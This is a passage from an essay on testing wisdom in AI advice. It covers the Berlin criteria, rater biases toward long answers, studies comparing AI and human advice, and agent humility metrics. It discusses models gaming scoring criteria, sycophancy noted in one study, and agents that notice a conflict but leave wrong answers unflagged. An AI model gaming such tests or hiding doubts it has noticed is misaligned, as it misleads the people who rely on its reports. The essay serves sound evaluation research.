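The all-purpose answer from earlier would have Martin gather more information, respect the colleague's values, consider the long-term consequences and review the situation in a few months. The following scores are estimates based on the Berlin manual's rules.

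| | All-purpose answer | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 4: several themes, none in depth | 2: stays close to the card |
| Procedural knowledge | 4: a first step and a second plan | 4: practical steps in a sensible order |
| Lifespan contextualism | 4: age, culture and family | 2: only the divorce |
| Value relativism | 4: allows for other people's values | 2: gives the driver's view no weight |
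| Uncertainty | 4: asks for information, plans a review | 2: treats the case as clear |
| Average | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Does the advice stop him from driving? | No | Yes |

The worse advice scores 1.6 points higher. Real raters might score more sensibly, because they discuss an ideal answer to each dilemma beforehand and could agree that tolerance is inappropriate in this one. But they are instructed not to judge the decision, so someone else should record the last row separately, and an answer that lets the man drive should fail whatever its average score.

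The direct answer isn't ideal either. A wiser one would stop the bus just as quickly, then discuss whether the colleague has a drinking problem, what will happen to his job, and how Martin might help without covering for him. That answer could score well on all five criteria, so a model can be firm without losing many points if it is firm about the right things.

If every dilemma of this kind called for firmness, a model could learn to always be firm. Researchers can prevent this by writing the cases in pairs. In the second version, the colleague arrives sober and on time, and Martin has only heard that the colleague was in a pub the night before. Here Martin should find out more before acting. A model gets credit only if it handles both versions well, so one that is always tentative or always firm would get half of the cases right but none of the pairs.

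To find cases with a clear answer, a panel could judge them beforehand and drop any on which its members disagree, but this would tend to leave the easy ones. For example, a strong current model would probably not let Martin's colleague drive. Researchers could make that case harder by burying the slurred speech in a long, sympathetic account of the divorce. The panel should also include people from different cultures, or it may mistake its own customs for universal values.

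### Raters with no scoring sheet

Baltes and Staudinger studied philosophical and historical writing and found that wisdom is hard to specify but "easily recognized when manifested". If so, raters should be able to judge an answer's wisdom without criteria. For human answers, such ratings reportedly correlate at .79 with scores based on the five criteria. This figure is second-hand, so it is best treated as a rough benchmark.

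A correlation of .79 would be close to the highest possible, because random error in either rating lowers the correlation. If both ratings had a reliability of .85, which was Cronbach's alpha for Berlin scores in the Austrian study, they would correlate at only .85 even if they measured exactly the same quality.

A much weaker link for model answers would be a warning sign, because it could mean that the answers contain what the scoring sheet asks for without striking readers as wise. But a correlation also falls when the answers are too similar. If r is the correlation for human answers and u is the spread of the model's scores divided by the spread of people's, the expected correlation for the model is:

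r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the model's scores vary half as much as people's, the correlation of .79 between the two ratings falls to .54 even without criterion-targeting. Targeting can also leave the correlation unchanged, as it would if it added exactly one point to every answer.

A better test would therefore compare levels as well. Researchers could use human answers to find the usual overall rating for each five-criteria score. Suppose human answers that score 5 on the criteria get an average overall rating of 4.8, while model answers that score 5 get 3.9. Readers would then be less impressed by the model's answers than by human answers with the same score, however strong the correlation.

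Glück and colleagues had student coders rate the overall wisdom of interviews in which people discussed a difficult event and a conflict from their own lives. These ratings correlated at only .20 and .22 with the same people's Berlin scores. These figures compare different texts by the same person, whereas the .79 compares two ratings of the same answer. Even among people, the quality of someone's answer about a stranger's problem only weakly predicts how wisely they talk about their own.

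Raters without a scoring sheet have their own ideas of wisdom. In *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, participants rated wise and unwise people on 19 characteristics. The ratings reflected two broad dimensions, reflective orientation and socio-emotional awareness, and the people participants considered wisest were high on both. None of the five Berlin criteria is mainly about socio-emotional awareness, so a warm answer could impress ordinary readers more than trained raters.

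A more serious problem is that ordinary raters may not know the Berlin criteria, but post-training may have given a model a lot of practice in pleasing people like them. A high rating from them would therefore be much less informative than a low one.

### Do people prefer advice from models?

In the best-known early study, Howe and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 answer 50 questions from ten advice columns. In the first survey, 404 people each read one question with two answers, GPT-4's and the columnist's, without being told which was which. They tended to find GPT-4's answer more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall. But GPT-4's answers were also about twice as long, averaging 281 words to the columnists' 142.

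In a second survey of 401 people, ChatGPT's answers were about as long as the columnists', and the results were similar. Judging from the published test statistics, about 73% thought ChatGPT's answer was better and 75% thought it was more balanced, so length doesn't explain the whole preference. People could not tell which answer came from a computer, yet 85% said they would rather have a human answer their own question. The columns were public, so GPT-4's training data may have included some of the questions and the columnists' replies.

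In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used more experienced raters. The 161 raters, who worked as teachers, counsellors, personnel managers or in similar jobs, read answers to posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. They preferred both GPT-4o and GPT-5 to the most popular human comment, and GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on nearly every quality. Three of the researchers also rated answers to 20 posts from after GPT-4o's training period. They also preferred GPT-4o to the top comment, so memory of the threads is unlikely to explain the result.

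People don't always prefer the model. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that participants rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten dimensions. One of the larger differences, 0.39 standard deviations, was in how well the advice fitted the person's situation. Yet participants thought the AI advice acknowledged risks and uncertainties more than advice from an online community did. A model that targeted wisdom criteria might well give advice like this, with frequent caveats and a poor fit to the case.

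A good impression may also have little effect on what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or decided without advice. Participants found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups.

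Raters may also favour an adviser who shares their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. When choosing whom to ask, people most often (40%) picked the adviser that argued from the person's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. People therefore did not simply reward agreement with their decision, but a wisdom test without criteria would still need raters with varied values, or it might measure how well a model's values match the raters'.

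### Length, polish and balance

Kumar and colleagues also had a language model improve the top Reddit comments. They told it to make minimal edits, but the average comment grew from 113 words to 317. In another version, the model followed suggestions from the professional raters and kept the comments to 120 words. When 49 new raters ranked these two versions and two improved GPT-4o answers, they most often put the long human comments first and the short ones last. Polish, length and added content changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The order also depended on the question, and raters preferred the improved GPT-4o answers when they considered long-term benefit.

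Models that act as raters often favour longer answers too. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested model judges in several languages. When people considered two answers equally good but a model judge did not, it chose the longer one 68.7% of the time, from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Human raters in Hindi also judged the longer answer more relevant in 85.6% of cases. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long answers, GPT-4o picked a long answer over a concise one that people preferred in 248 of the 419 cases (59%) where it disagreed with them.

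Raters may be right to prefer longer answers if those answers contain more information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from content by comparing 50 answers with padded versions that add words but no new facts. A Claude judge slightly preferred the unpadded answers (a bias of −0.12) and chose the complete answer over a shortened one 96% of the time. A preference for padding is therefore avoidable, and wisdom researchers could screen their human and model raters with the same test.

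The mix of test cases can also hide a bias. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), models judged answers to questions about images. They were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative-looking answer was wrong in 32% of cases, but only slightly more often than chance when it was wrong in half. A rater who favors thoughtful-sounding answers could likewise seem accurate on ordinary dilemmas and fail on ones like Martin's.

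There is less evidence about whether balance itself improves ratings. Most people in the second survey by Howe and colleagues found ChatGPT's answer both more balanced and better, but this doesn't show that they thought it was better because it was more balanced. To test this, researchers could add a paragraph of "on the other hand" remarks to half of the answers and an equally long paragraph of practical detail to the rest.

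Using only one model as a rater would be especially risky. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) reports that the choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in interview scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained only 10.5%. A model's general severity or leniency cancels out if it scores everyone, but another 8.1% of the variation came from models scoring particular people differently, which does not. Requiring several models to agree is a sensible minimum, but they could agree because they all score long answers higher.

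### Humility in words and in conduct

It is easy to write "I may be wrong". It should be harder to notice a mistake, look for better evidence and change course. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, studied this in AI agents, which are models that can search the web and use other tools over many steps. Some of their tasks were research questions on which the model started with a confident but false belief. They scored three kinds of behaviour:

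- *Identify*: the agent notices a conflict or gap in what it knows
- *Solve*: after noticing, it makes a new attempt to settle the matter and then finishes the task
- *Escalate*: if its final answer is wrong, it at least tells the user that the answer is uncertain

Agents often noticed a problem but did not mention it. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 90% for Identify on one set of tasks, but its wrong answers often contained no warning. Across agents and tasks, Escalate rates were lower where accuracy was higher, falling from about 38% to under 10%.

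The researchers then added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence, name unresolved conflicts and report scores for the three behaviours. This is close to an experiment on criteria exposure, because it told the agents what was being measured. On one set of research questions, MoNaCo, Escalate rates changed as follows:

| Agent | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
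| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 1.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen-Agent with Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 44.9% |

The instruction made GPT-5 admit uncertainty much more often, but its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. This fits the idea that humble wording is easy to produce on request.

The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Escalate counts warnings only on wrong answers. An agent that attached "this may be wrong" to every answer would score 100%. A better measure would subtract the share of right answers that carry a warning from the share of wrong answers that do, which would give that agent 0. Identify penalises false alarms, but only mildly. If half the tasks contain a conflict, an agent that reports one every time still scores 67%.

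Solve comes closer to measuring conduct, but an agent can satisfy it with a pointless search because it scores the attempt rather than the result. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether humble conduct is harder to imitate, though it does suggest that a good test should check whether new information changes what the agent does.

Wisdom researchers could write dilemmas in which the interviewer answers the participant's questions. In the Berlin test, a participant who asks whether Joyce's son wants her to move in gets credit for asking but no answer. In a revised test, the interviewer would say that he doesn't. A model that had asked only to seem humble might then give the same advice it would have given anyway. Developers could train a model to use the answer, but a model that reliably asks the right question and changes its advice accordingly is no longer just imitating humility,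 because it gives the person who needs advice most of humility's practical benefit.

### Can outsiders check a secret test?

Secret criteria protect a test from models that would tailor their answers to them, but they also prevent outsiders from checking whether the rules are sensible, whether the raters followed them, or whether someone changed them after seeing the results. This is a serious objection for a concept as disputed as wisdom. A psychologist who thinks the Berlin criteria leave out compassion, for example, would want to know whether the secret ones do too.

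Researchers could solve much of this problem by withholding the detailed scoring rules until after the test. At the start, they could publish the definition of wisdom, the results from human participants and a cryptographic hash of the rules, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. After the test, they would release the rules, dilemmas, answers and ratings so that others could check the code and rescore the answers.

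Like dilemmas, criteria are no longer secret once they are released, so each round needs new criteria and a new validation study, and scores from different rounds are hard to compare. Researchers could link the rounds by keeping a few criteria secret and using them several times, but outsiders would have to wait longer to check those criteria.

In the meantime, independent custodians could hold the criteria and run the test themselves. They would let a few critics inspect the criteria in confidence and accept no money that depends on the results. They should also give developers only a total score and limit the number of attempts, because repeated testing distorts results even if the criteria never leak. If a developer submits ten equally good versions of a model and reports only the best result, that result will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. With a standard error of 0.15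 points, the model would seem to have gained 0.23 points with no improvement in its judgment.
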